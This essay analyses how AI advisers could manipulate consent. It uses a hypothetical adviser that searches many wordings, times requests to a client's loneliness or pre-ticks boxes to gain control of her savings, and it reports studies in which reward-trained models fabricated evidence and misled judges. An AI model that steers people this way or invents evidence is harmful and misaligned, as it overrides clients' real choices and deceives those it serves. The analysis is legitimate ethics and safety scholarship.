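But secrecy alone need not make a rational listener worse off. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, imagine a seller who tests a product in private, as many times as it can, and then chooses which results to show, though it can't fake any. The product is equally likely to be good or bad, and the buyer wants to be 75% sure it is good before she buys. If the seller can run ten tests on average, a favourable result from a single test would, taken at face value, make the product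 about 95% likely to be good. But the buyer knows that the seller may be showing her the best of several results, so she puts the chance at 75% and buys. The seller does exactly as well as if it had publicly committed to a rule, and the buyer does no worse.

None of these listeners loses on average by listening, though she may be unlucky in a particular case. A rational listener who correctly understands how the message came about changes course only when she expects to do at least as well by it, because she can always ignore the message. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that if persuasion systematically harms real listeners, limited rationality may be part of the reason. A false belief about the asker could have the same effect. For example, even a flawless reasoner can lose money if she thinks the seller ran one test when it ran ten.

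### Sixty ways to ask

An AI system that can predict replies makes such a false belief very easy to hold, because it can try out a request without the other person noticing. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) formally models this kind of search. It defines a framing as a message that shifts what the listener believes even though the sender chose it before learning the facts. Its example is a slogan for a clothing line, which is the same whether a particular garment is good or bad. The paper uses language models both to estimate how an audience would take each slogan and to look for better ones, so the search needs no real customers.

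An illustrative calculation shows how such a search could affect consent. Suppose, as before, that three in ten of the adviser's proposals are good, and that with any one wording the teacher agrees to 30% of good proposals (*a*) and 5% of bad ones (*b*). The adviser drafts *n* wordings, predicts her reply to each without error, and sends one that will get a yes if there is one. If the wordings succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ for a good proposal and 1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ for a bad one.

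| Wordings considered | Yes to a good proposal | Yes to a bad proposal | Ratio | Share of accepted proposals that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% | 6 | 72% |
| 5 | 83% | 23% | 3.7 | 61% |
| 10 | 97% | 40% | 2.4 | 51% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 64% | 1.6 | 40% |
| 60 | almost 100% | 95% | 1.05 | 31% |

When the adviser can choose from sixty wordings, her yes is almost no evidence that the proposal is good, since it raises the chance only from 30% to 31%. If the adviser uses a single wording, then out of 100 proposals she accepts on average 9 good ones and 3.5 bad ones, for a net gain of 5.5. If it searches through sixty, she accepts nearly all of the 30 good ones and about 67 of the 70 bad ones, for a net loss of about 37.

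She could avoid the loss by refusing everything, and she would if she knew the adviser had searched for wording she would accept, but she sees only one polite request. A human salesman who tried sixty versions aloud would reveal what he was doing by the third, whereas the adviser's discarded drafts don't appear in the conversation. The same request could come from an adviser that always uses that wording or from one that chose it because it predicted she would agree. Her yes is good evidence in the first case and very poor evidence in the second.

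The assumption of independence usually overstates the search's power, because someone who dislikes a proposal under one description will often dislike it under the others too. Suppose she would refuse half of the bad proposals however the adviser worded them, while everything else, including the average success of a single wording, stays the same. With sixty wordings, the ratio is then about 2, which is much better than 1.05, though she still loses slightly on average.

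Perfect prediction is an even stronger assumption, because current systems forecast individual choices poorly. Suppose a predictor correctly approves 80% of the wordings that would work and wrongly approves 20% of those that wouldn't. If the adviser picks any approved wording, and the predictor's errors are also independent, she accepts 63% of good proposals and 17% of bad ones. She is still about 3.6 times as likely to accept a good proposal as a bad one, so her yes is useful evidence, but she accepts more than three times as many bad proposals as she would if the adviser used one fixed wording.

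Dütting and colleagues also found theoretical obstacles. When the sender can change only the framing, a small error in predicting the listener's belief can greatly reduce the sender's payoff. Finding even an approximately best framing is also NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every large case. These obstacles matter much less when the asker has sixty drafts and needs only one that works than when the asker wants the best possible wording.

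### Why people fail to discount

The teacher's mistake is to take a selected message at face value. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) studies a version of this mistake in which everyone can see the facts and the persuader supplies only an interpretation. An entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor who has no other information and thinks all five had the same chance of success will put the sixth company's chance at 57%. The entrepreneur replies that things changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. Under that interpretation, the chance is 80%.

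The entrepreneur's story also fits the record better. If all five companies had the same unknown chance of success, the probability of this exact sequence of failures and successes is 1.7%. If the chance changed after the second company, the probability of the sequence is 8.3%. An investor who prefers whichever account makes the facts more likely will therefore adopt his, even if it is false. She doesn't allow for the fact that he picked the breaking point after seeing where the failures were. Schwartzstein and Sunderam compare this to the trouble scientists have allowing for multiple hypothesis testing, in which a researcher tries many analyses and may report only the one that worked.

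Unlike the rational judge, this investor can end up worse off on average than she would with no advice. In the model, a persuader facing several listeners does better when he can send each a private message, because different people find different stories convincing. An AI adviser has this advantage because it talks to each client separately. Listeners in the model never come up with their own interpretations, which is too pessimistic about people thinking over their savings. But when the economists allowed for somewhat more sceptical listeners, their main results stayed much the same.

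### Searches that nobody planned

Training can select an adviser's requests for their effect beforehand, even if the adviser never drafts sixty messages. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model produce many outputs and rewards some of them, which makes similar outputs more likely. If the developer rewards outputs that get people to agree, the model will drift towards whatever gets agreement, whether or not anyone wanted it to manipulate people.

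In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) observed this in a setting close to the prosecutor's. They used 1,221 cases from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One language model acted as the prosecutor and was supposed to use only the evidence supplied. Another acted as a juror and reported its probability of convicting after each of three exchanges. The team rewarded the prosecutor for raising that probability, with a small bonus for correct formatting.

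After 100 training steps, the smaller of the two main prosecutor models raised a stubborn juror's belief, which started at 10%, by an average of 0.86, up from 0.49 before training. The claims it fabricated for stubborn jurors also rose, from about one per case to more than six. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from dishonest ones. Fabrication also increased in two tasks outside the training, persuading a buyer to view a house and a patient to change her diet.

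Some of these fabrications seem to have been inadvertent, in almost Kumar's sense. When the researchers asked the models whether claims they had invented themselves were true, the models often said yes, and they became worse at spotting such claims as training went on. The jurors were language models, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have reacted. But it does show that rewarding a model only for being believed can teach it to invent evidence, which breaks a rule that the results about rational listeners depend on.

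The best-known evidence with human judges is now in doubt. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on a stand-in for human approval. Afterwards people approved more of the models' answers, although the answers were hardly more accurate. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) checked the code for the main task, in which a model answered questions about a story. The code cut the stories so short that in 86% to 88% of cases the model lacked the information it needed to answer, and the system that scored its answers was given none of the story. They corrected and reran one setting, also using a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not repeat the part with human judges, and they accept that training on human feedback creates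 an incentive to mislead.

The failed result still shows the limits of a check by a scorer that hasn't seen the story. The scorer has little to go on except how convincing an answer sounds, so its approval can't do much to separate right answers from wrong ones. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll withheld the text again in a further run, most of the gain in accuracy disappeared.

### Husbands and wives

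A yes can still be valid consent when the asker can predict it. Married people often predict each other's answers, and we don't think this voids their agreements. If predictability ruined consent, permission would be worth less the better two people knew each other, which is absurd.

A wife who foresees her husband's answer doesn't change it, just as a waiter who predicts a regular customer's order for soup doesn't change the order. She may even mention only the plans she expects him to like, so that he says yes to every one. He still accepts the same plans he would have accepted if she had mentioned them all, so his yes is as good a guide as before to which plans are good. Unbroken agreement is therefore not a sign that anything has gone wrong.

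If an adviser can produce proposals easily, its foresight is dangerous even when it doesn't influence the answers. At the rates used earlier, it could draw up sixty bad trades, predict which three the teacher would mistakenly accept, and show her only those. Every trade she accepted would then be bad for her, even though the adviser used one fixed wording and changed none of her answers.

The timing of a request can make consent better or worse. If the wife waits until Saturday because her husband is too tired to think properly on a Thursday night, his answer will be a better guide to what he wants. If she waits for the one evening in sixty when he would agree to anything, choosing the evening has the same effect as choosing among the sixty wordings. The asker's reason for choosing a moment matters more than whether it chose one. By that standard, the adviser that waits for a market fall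 before asking for standing authority misuses its timing if it waits because its client will then say yes, but it could defend the same delay if it waited because she would then understand the risks better.

Being able to predict each other also protects couples. A husband who finds his favourite dinner on the table on an ordinary weekday wonders what his wife is about to ask for, and he discounts her timing, much as Arieli and Stewart's buyer discounts a favourable test. The teacher has no such experience of the adviser's habits, although the adviser has two years of her messages. For now, AI systems are weak at predicting individuals, which gives her some protection, but she would lose it if their forecasts improved, and she might not notice.

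### An adviser that means well

The harm so far has come from askers trying to get a yes, so the natural remedy is an adviser whose only goal is the teacher's good. Suppose it judges each proposal correctly 90% of the time, then words the proposal so that she will accept it if the adviser judged it good and reject it if not. Of 100 proposals, 30 of them good, she accepts 27 good ones and 7 bad ones. Her net gain is 20, compared with 5.5 when she judged fixed requests by herself.

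She has benefited from this arrangement, but her answers no longer tell the adviser anything, because they only repeat its own opinion. If it wrongly thinks a proposal is good for her, perhaps because it doesn't know about her plans for her nephew, it will find the words that get her to agree, and her answer won't reveal the mistake. This is what Kumar feared, even though the adviser means well and asks for her permission every time.

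Suppose instead that the adviser recommends the same proposals in a fixed wording and lets her decide, and that her mistakes are independent of the adviser's. At the earlier rates, she would accept about 8 of the good proposals and reject nearly all of the bad ones, so about 96% of those she accepted would be good. Her net gain would be only about 8, because she would turn down most of the good proposals. On these numbers she is better off when the adviser steers her, which is a serious argument for letting it do so.

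The argument depends on the adviser being right 90% of the time. If it were right only half the time, steering would get her to accept 15 good proposals and 35 bad ones, and she would lose 20 instead of gaining 20. Nobody could learn this from her answers, because she would still agree to everything the adviser thought was good for her.

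## Where does persuasion end and manipulation begin?

An AI adviser that looks for the wording its client will accept is steering her, but people steer one another all the time, usually without doing wrong. A woman who wears a good suit to a job interview is trying to influence the employer without arguing with him or threatening him. Manipulation therefore can't include every influence between rational persuasion and coercion, although some ethicists have placed it on a continuum between the two.

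The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by Robert Noggle in March 2026) starts with Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans but hasn't persuaded her with reasons. He might now charm her, nag her, make her feel guilty, exaggerate the advantages of his plan, or undermine her confidence until she relies on his judgement. Most of us would call these tactics manipulative, but it is hard to say what they have in common. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent, but they agree much less about what counts as manipulation. We therefore can't be sure that the retired teacher's signature shows consent until we know whether her adviser manipulated her.

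### Influence that people can't see

In 2019 Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Their definition fits the case of the shoppers who chose sponsored e-books without noticing that an AI system had steered them. It also explains why manipulation seems opposed to reason, since people can't think critically about an influence they haven't noticed.

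However, Klenk (2024) points out in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* that plenty of manipulation happens in the open. An estate agent might bake cookies before a viewing so that the house smells like a home, and buyers who know why she did it may still like the house more. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide his intention. Defining manipulation as hidden influence also includes too much, because psychologists trace many ordinary decisions to processes outside awareness, and most of these involve no manipulation.

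Klenk also has a moral objection to defining manipulation as hidden. Under that definition, exposing manipulation ends it, so the natural remedy is to train victims to be more observant, when we ought to be restraining the manipulator. *Online manipulation*, a 2022 survey of the field, lists opacity among the "aggravating factors" that can make manipulation more effective or harder to contest. Opacity seems better treated that way than as part of the definition.

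Anyone who keeps the definition must also say what has to be hidden. The teacher knows that her adviser wants standing authority over her savings, and she can read the whole request, but she can't see how the adviser chose the words.

### Influence that goes round reason

Another group of accounts contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion and holds that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. The clearest case is a hypothetical subliminal message to drink Coke that works as well as people have feared, changing what viewers do without their thinking about it at all.

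The account, taken that strictly, misses nearly all manipulation. Tonya may think very hard about Irving's nagging and guilt trips, and none of his tactics completely stops her from deliberating. But broadening the account to cover every influence that isn't rational would include far too much. A graphic film about texting at the wheel may frighten drivers while telling them nothing new. A parent who asks a child how she would like it if someone took her toys is appealing to her feelings. We also believe a reliable friend without deliberating, and the friend hasn't manipulated us.

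The philosopher Moti Gorin doubts that manipulators need to bypass or subvert reason. He defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and it can work through the target's own rational thinking. A salesman might give one customer sound arguments and flatter the next, in each case because that is what will sell to her. Massimo Renzo (2025) adds that a manipulator exploits the target's ability to act on reasons to make her fall short of doing so.

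These views fit AI persuaders better than the example of the subliminal advertisement does, because people who argue with a chatbot read what it writes and think about it. But Noggle notes that there are several kinds of reasons, and it is unclear which kind a manipulator fails to track. For example, delegating might be best for the teacher's finances, while she cares more about keeping control. An adviser that appealed to her financial interest would track one kind of reason but not the other.

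### Tricks and indifference

Noggle's 1996 account treats manipulation as a kind of trickery in which the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires, emotions or attention fall short of certain standards. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the decision. The account explains well why we call Shakespeare's Iago a manipulator, since he fills Othello with false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. In this early version, the standards are the manipulator's own, an approach that Werner (2024) calls "influencer-centered" in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*. Someone who sincerely believes a bad argument can therefore pass it on without manipulating anyone.

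Peer pressure is harder to explain as a trick. A boy whose friends will drop him unless he smokes can give in without believing anything false. In his book *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle replies that such a boy acts against his own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. He now defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, either a faulty mental state or an akratic choice. Critics may not accept that pressure always works this way, since a boy who decides that his friends are worth a cigarette could be following his own judgement.

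Klenk objects that some manipulators aren't trying to trick anybody. Suppose a website owner uses software that tests different versions of a page and automatically adopts whichever sells most. The winning version may make it exhausting to cancel a subscription. The owner only wanted sales, and perhaps never looked at the design. He may still have manipulated his customers on Klenk's account, which defines manipulation as influence that aims to be effective but whose method isn't chosen in order to reveal reasons. A fraudster who texts a parent while posing as a child in distress also fits this definition, since he would tell the truth if it made him as much money.

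Of these accounts, this one is the most useful for judging an AI adviser, because it focuses on why the adviser chose one way of asking over another. But the interview suit is a problem for it too. The candidate wears the suit to get the job, with little thought of revealing reasons to the employer, yet she hasn't manipulated him. Klenk could answer that the suit reveals how seriously she takes the job, but many advertisers could just as easily defend their methods this way.

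### Does a manipulator have to mean it?

If manipulation requires trying to lead someone astray, the concept is hard to apply to machines. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, notes that it is very controversial whether present AI systems have beliefs or intentions. Even if they do, it would be hard to establish which ones led to a particular message. We also can't always look to a human's intentions instead. If a political campaign has a language model write a personal text to every voter, some of the texts could be misleading without anyone on the staff knowing or wanting it.

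Human manipulators don't always have clear intentions either. Marcia Baron argues that someone can manipulate by intending to get another person to do something while being reckless about how. Kate Manne describes a woman called Joan who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan is plausibly trying to make them feel guilty without consciously intending to. Small children can be manipulative before they can form the complicated intentions that some theories require.

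In *Manipulative Machines*, Pepp, Sterken and colleagues (2022) tentatively favour changing our concept of manipulation to make better sense of what machines do. But they explain in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* that simply removing intention from the concept would go too far. In their example, another person triggers a sudden desire in Daniel to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a former relationship. The desire bypasses his rational decision-making, but the other person hasn't manipulated him. A revised concept has to cover social media companies' algorithms but not Daniel's case.

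Klenk's account can do this if we ask about the function of an influence instead of the intention behind it. The other person's behaviour didn't have the function of giving Daniel that desire. When software tries out many notifications and keeps the ones that bring people back to an app, those notifications do have the function of bringing people back, because that effect is why they were kept. Training can also select an adviser's way of asking for its effect, as it did with the prosecutor model that learned to invent evidence. We can find out what a system's methods were selected for without settling whether it has a mind, though we would need to know how its developer trained it.

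Outsiders can often see only the conversations. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing generative AI, leaves intent out of its working definition of deception because an auditor can't identify intent from a transcript. The auditor instead looks for material misrepresentation, judged against the documents and facts that the audit accepts as true. This includes selective omission and false suggestions created by how one turn of a conversation relates to another. The method would expose an adviser that left out the fees, but it would be much less useful against one that stated all the facts in the most effective of sixty drafts, because the other fifty-nine are not in the transcript.

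### The choice she would endorse

Tarsney avoids the problem of machine intention by looking at the effect on the listener. He defines a statement as manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move the person's behaviour further from what she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions". Under those conditions, she has reviewed all the relevant information available to humanity as a whole, such as what is on the public internet, and has had enough time to think about a choice of that difficulty. He does not assume that she reasons well or draws the right conclusions.

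For a simple choice, let *O* be the option she would take if the speaker said nothing, and *O*′ the option she tends to take after hearing the statement. The statement is manipulative if, from the semi-ideal position, she would regard *O*′ as worse than *O* in her actual circumstances. Her actual circumstances matter because she might want her real self to act differently from her better-informed self. For example, a teacher who had already studied everything about delegated trading would not need to read more, but she might well tell her real self to read the contract before signing.

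The standard is her own view, not an expert's view of what is good for her, because Tarsney wants to rule out paternalism. If deception meant leading people away from what the evidence supports, an AI system could hide evidence of a vaccine's side effects without deceiving anyone, if doing so led people to the correct belief that vaccines are generally safe.

A true statement can fail Tarsney's test, such as a politician's claim that "some people" may pay higher taxes under her plan when she knows that everybody will. A statement can also fail when the listener knows that someone is trying to influence her, because Tarsney doesn't consider secrecy essential to manipulation. Researchers could in principle apply the test by comparing what people choose with no message, what they choose after an AI system's message, and what they endorse after thorough research and plenty of time. He estimates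 that evaluating a single model this way would take at least thousands of hours of human work.

His test works less well as a guide to consent, because it judges the result and ignores the method. Suppose the adviser invents a client who lost everything by acting too slowly, and the frightened teacher signs. If she would have endorsed signing after proper research, then by his test the story was not manipulative with respect to that choice, because it moved her in the right direction. But the lie surely still wronged her. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) takes nearly the opposite view, that deception always seriously harms the process of deciding because it bypasses rational thought.

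Semi-ideal conditions also leave out the adviser's private forecasts of the teacher's answers, which she would want to know. They cover only public information, such as the fees that rival firms charge. She could read everything available, endorse the arrangement, and never learn why the request came when it did.

The definition also covers some innocent remarks. An accurate comment about low fees may push someone towards a contract she would reject after reading everything else. Tarsney accepts this breadth because he wants stricter standards for AI than for humans. People are roughly equal in their ability to mislead each other, and they have learned to allow for a salesman's enthusiasm. They have had no such practice with AI systems, which may become far better than any salesman at choosing true statements that mislead.

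### Three requests to the teacher

Suppose the adviser has three ways to ask the teacher for standing authority. In the first, it sends her forty true statements about delegated trading, including the fees and the risk of loss. It chose these from several hundred because it predicts that they will move her most. In the second, it sends a short, plain request with the fees at the top, and does so on a Sunday evening because her messages suggest that she is lonely and that she agrees to more when she is. In the third, it sends her an annual form with the box that grants the authority already ticked. A clear explanation is beside the box, but the adviser knows that most clients leave ticked boxes alone.

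Leaving aside whether the adviser can intend anything, the accounts give these answers to whether each request is manipulative:

| Account | Forty true claims | Lonely evening | Ticked box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes, if she can't easily learn how it chose them | Yes, unless she notices the timing | Unclear: she can see the tick but may not notice its effect on her |
| Bypassing reason | No, because she reads and weighs them | Unclear: she deliberates, but her mood affects the result | Yes, if she returns the form without deciding |
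| Trickery | Only if they give her a lopsided picture | Only if she agrees against her better judgement | Only if she wrongly takes the tick for sincere advice |
| Indifference | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tarsney's test | Only if she would think the authority worse on informed reflection | Same answer | Same answer |

The accounts agree most about the extreme cases. Suppose the forty claims make her forget the fees, she doesn't know how the adviser selected them, and she would refuse if she had all the facts and a free week. The request is then manipulative on every account except the one about bypassing reason. If instead the adviser picks the claims most relevant to her decision, asks on a morning when she reads carefully, and leaves the box blank, the request is acceptable on nearly every account, as long as she would stand by her answer.

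Between clear persuasion and clear manipulation, the accounts differ because they use different criteria. Two advisers might send a person the same forty claims in the same order, one having chosen the most relevant claims and the other the most effective. Only the second adviser is manipulative on Klenk's account, although the person can't tell the two messages apart. On Tarsney's test, the advisers are either both manipulative or both innocent, since the words have the same effect. Neither is manipulative on the account about bypassing reason, which is a serious weakness because AI's success in changing opinions has been correlated with the number of factual claims it makes.

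The trickery account has trouble explaining the lonely evening because the adviser waits for the teacher's loneliness but doesn't cause it, and loneliness may be an appropriate emotion for someone who has spoken to nobody since Friday. Noggle's later account handles this case better. If the teacher signs because she doesn't want the conversation to end, while knowing that she ought to think it over first, her choice is akratic and the adviser has exploited it.

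Defaults have more defenders. They are a kind of "nudge", a subtle, non-coercive influence meant to help people choose better. A cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level, and it might as well be fruit. A surgeon has to describe an operation somehow, and some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose it if they hear of a 90% survival rate than of a 10% fatality rate. Defenders argue that when some influence is unavoidable, choosing it deliberately can't be manipulative.

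The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this with an example. Jones is riding a crowded subway to a job interview and can't help bumping into other passengers. He recognises a rival for the job and deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse bumping his rival off the train. Similarly, the adviser must put its facts in some order, but that doesn't justify using whichever order gets a yes. The ticked box is even harder to defend, because the adviser could have left it blank.

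If the teacher returns the form without noticing the box, she never gave permission, just like the immigrant in Hurd's vaccination case. We may not need a theory of manipulation here, because there is no consent for manipulation to invalidate.

### The developers' rules

AI companies have written rules about influence while philosophers still argue over how to define manipulation. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic intends for its model Claude. Anthropic treats the document as the final authority on how Claude should behave, so any other training or instruction should be consistent with it. Its disclosure test treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign of manipulation.

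The test partly resembles the hidden-influence account, but it avoids Klenk's complaint about burdening the victim because the influencer, who knows about the discarded drafts, has to apply it. To pass, the adviser would have to be comfortable telling the teacher that it had waited until she was lonely because she would then be easier to persuade. It is hard to imagine a decent adviser saying that. The forty claims also look suspect if the adviser chose them because they were the most likely to move her.

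The ticked box shows a weakness in the test. A firm might willingly explain that it ticks the box because most clients leave it ticked, and the explanation might not change what they do. Influence often still works when it is disclosed, as it did on the e-book shoppers even when a label marked the sponsored books. The test also depends on the character of whatever applies it, since an adviser that training had made shameless would be comfortable disclosing anything. And an adviser can be comfortable with the idea of disclosing its methods without ever telling the teacher about them.

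The test can still be useful as a warning sign even though it doesn't catch every case of manipulation, but passing it doesn't show that an influence is innocent.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's published rules for its models, includes a commitment not to let anyone use the models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. This commitment concerns what the company will permit, whereas a model can apply Anthropic's test to its own next message. OpenAI's summary of an earlier version comes closer to such a test. It says that models should help users make their own best decisions, which includes "avoiding steering users with an agenda". Like Klenk's account, this rule concerns the reason for the influence, so even influence that everyone can see may violate it.

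But the agenda might not be the model's own. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI explains that it wants models to follow a chain of command that includes instructions from developers as well as users. A savings firm that built its adviser on such a model would be the developer, and it might want as many standing authorities as possible. How far the rule protected the teacher would then depend on whether the model recognised an ordinary business instruction as an agenda.

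### Manipulation and choice

In 2005 the philosopher Sarah Buss argued that our duty not to manipulate or deceive each other has relatively little to do with autonomy. Manipulators don't take away their targets' ability to choose, and usually rely on it. She also thinks an autonomous person would not rationally refuse all manipulation, since it pervades human relations and is often harmless or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which people often cultivate, and may have to cultivate, through manipulative behaviour. If Buss is right, the teacher who signs on a lonely evening has made her own decision, and it is less clear why her consent should be invalid.

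Buss's opponents can reply that autonomy involves more than choosing. Someone with false information may keep her values and her powers of reasoning, but she is less able to achieve the ends she has chosen. They can also accept what Buss says about love but argue that the manipulation an autonomous person would agree to is not the wrongful kind. Renzo's account also supports their position. He agrees with Buss that manipulation leaves the target's capacity to choose intact, but he locates the wrong in the manipulator's use of that capacity for his own ends.

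The teacher's case seems to favour these replies. Patricia Greenspan suggests that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of the relationship in which it occurs. Lovers expect to be charmed, but a client expects her adviser to tell her what she needs to know. Sophie Gibert (2023) offers a more sceptical view, that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right, such as the teacher's right to her money. We can't use this view to determine whether the teacher's consent is valid, though, because the adviser infringes her right to the money only if her consent is invalid.

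Even if manipulation is usually wrong, it doesn't always void consent. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) distinguishes manipulative acts from manipulated behaviour, and an adviser could do the first without causing the second. Suppose the teacher has been tired of approving trades for months and would have agreed to any honest request. The adviser still chose the lonely evening for its effect, and we can criticise it for that. But the timing made no difference to her answer, so there is little reason to treat her permission as invalid.

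If every trace of manipulation voided consent, other people could also use the rule against the teacher. Her nephew, who hopes to inherit, could search two years of messages for a compliment or a suspiciously well-timed question, then demand the end of an arrangement that she likes. The writer Sarah Skwire accuses the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller of being too quick to see manipulation when poorer people make choices that the two economists consider irrational.

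Her consent is much more doubtful if she would have refused at almost any time other than that lonely evening. The adviser would then have got control of her savings by choosing the moment when her judgement was weakest. The demands on valid consent also rise with the importance of the decision. Steering someone towards one e-book over another may leave the sale valid, while the same degree of influence could invalidate a standing authority over all her savings.

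On this view, a judge would have to know how the teacher would have answered an honest request. The teacher may not know herself, especially after months of living with the arrangement. The adviser's forecasts of her replies might be the best evidence, but they belong to the party that wants her signature to count as valid consent.

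## What makes consent informed when one side knows far more?

Suppose the adviser tells the retired teacher that, once she signs, it may make a losing trade before she hears about it. Telling her this is disclosure. She understands it if she could explain to a friend that the adviser can lose her money without asking her first. Appreciation also requires her to see how this bears on her own life, for example that the money for her new roof could be gone by the time she opens her statement. LIMSWiki, an online reference work, lists appreciation among the abilities that make up the capacity to decide, but someone who has the ability may not use it on a given evening.

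Volunteers in medical research can meet the first two demands but fail the third. Many have a "therapeutic misconception", mistaking research procedures for care designed to benefit them. A woman may hear that a computer will pick her treatment at random, and be able to repeat this, but still believe that her doctor would never let her get the worse one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the usual view, that a person's consent is informed when she has received full disclosure and fully understands it. Some philosophers doubt that she has to understand all of it.

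### Two volunteers who understand the same facts

Bromwich and Millum (2013), in *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation*, argue against the usual view with two cases. A drug has risks A, B, C and D. One researcher knows only about A and B, because nobody has discovered the others. She tells a volunteer about both, adds that there may be unknown risks, and he agrees. His consent seems valid. A second researcher also knows about C but tells her volunteer exactly what the first one said, and he agrees too. His consent seems invalid, although he understands just as much as the first volunteer. The second researcher has taken control of his decision by choosing which facts he could consider.

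Bromwich and Millum call this "fraudulent disclosure", and it doesn't require bad intentions. In 1963, researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients. The doctor who obtained most of the consents told patients that the injection was a skin test for immunity and that the lump it caused would disappear within weeks. The team avoided the word "cancer" because they thought it would frighten people needlessly. Bromwich and Millum take that worry as evidence that the patients should have heard the word, since hearing it might have led them to refuse.

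If disclosure exists to prevent this kind of control, it can succeed even when the listener doesn't understand all of it. *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (Millum and Bromwich, 2021) concludes that a person must understand only that someone is asking for her consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she would be permitting. A patient who says yes to a blood draw because she mistakes the request for a question about traffic hasn't consented. But someone can consent to lend a car for an hour without knowing why the borrower wants it. On this account, the teacher must understand that the adviser will be able to trade without asking her. She doesn't need to understand how much she might lose, as long as she had a fair opportunity to find out.

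If people had to understand everything relevant to know what they were agreeing to, nobody could consent to medical research, because the researchers themselves don't yet know whether the drug works. A defender of the usual view could instead require a volunteer to understand only the relevant facts that the researcher knows. But it is hard to see why the researcher's knowledge should affect whether the volunteer knows what he is agreeing to.

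The minimal view also has an awkward consequence. Millum and Bromwich imagine Billy, who has epilepsy and stares out of the window while a doctor explains a trial that will implant a device in his brain. He knows that surgeons will open his skull, so his consent may well be valid. They agree that enrolling him still seems wrong, and they suggest that researchers have a separate duty to help people decide well, which becomes stricter as the stakes rise. An adviser helping someone decide about their savings would therefore have nearly the same duties under both views. But if the adviser explains everything properly and the teacher still doesn't understand the risks, she has given no valid permission on the usual view, whereas on the minimal view she may have given valid permission and decided badly.

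Manson and O'Neill (2007) argue in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* that the usual view treats information as a substance that flows from doctor to patient. They say this view focuses on the message and neglects the act of communicating. They see consent as a waiver, in which a patient sets aside a particular obligation others owe her, such as not to cut her. Heart surgery therefore demands a different standard of consent from taking a pulse. They also argue that consent can never be fully specific, and that patients ultimately depend on well-placed trust, which requires a way of holding doctors to account. A 2008 review in *Philosophy in Review* found the book's argument important but complained that it had almost no case studies.

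When the teacher signs, she waives her expectation that nobody will move her money without asking, but not her expectation that the adviser will describe the arrangement fairly. Treating consent as a waiver therefore lets us object to a slanted request without first settling how many facts she has to understand. The appeal to trust helps her less, because she has little basis for trusting an adviser when she can't see how it chooses its words.

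### What research volunteers take in

The dispute has practical importance because people often misunderstand the consent forms they sign. In a 2001 survey of American cancer patients in clinical trials, which Millum and Bromwich cite, 29% wrongly agreed that researchers had already proved the trial treatment to be the best for their type of cancer, and another 40% were unsure. In the same survey, 64% did not recognise that the trial carried risks beyond those of standard treatment. The forms are part of the problem. One study found that the standard wording American medical schools supplied for consent forms suited readers at about tenth-grade level, when roughly half of American adults read at eighth-grade level or below.

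Better explanations don't always make consent informed. In 2019 Laura Beskow and Kevin Weinfurt asked a panel of experts to agree on the facts that someone must understand before donating samples to a biobank, a store of tissue and data for research. A third of potential donors still failed to understand at least one of these facts after researchers had gone over the facts again and retested the donors. The experts were then shown this result. For several of the facts, more than 30% of the experts were unwilling to exclude people who hadn't understood that fact, even though the panel itself had listed it as necessary.

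In *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, Dougherty (2020) points out that if patients had to understand everything that doctors disclose, malpractice would be widespread. If no practical reform could ensure that they understood, requiring it would also rule out valuable treatment and research. These consequences are some reason to doubt the usual view that informed consent requires understanding, but they don't refute it. An AI adviser could also meet the requirement more easily than a doctor. It can explain a fee repeatedly without getting tired and test the client after each attempt, so it has a poor excuse for not checking that the client understood.

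### What the adviser would have to tell her

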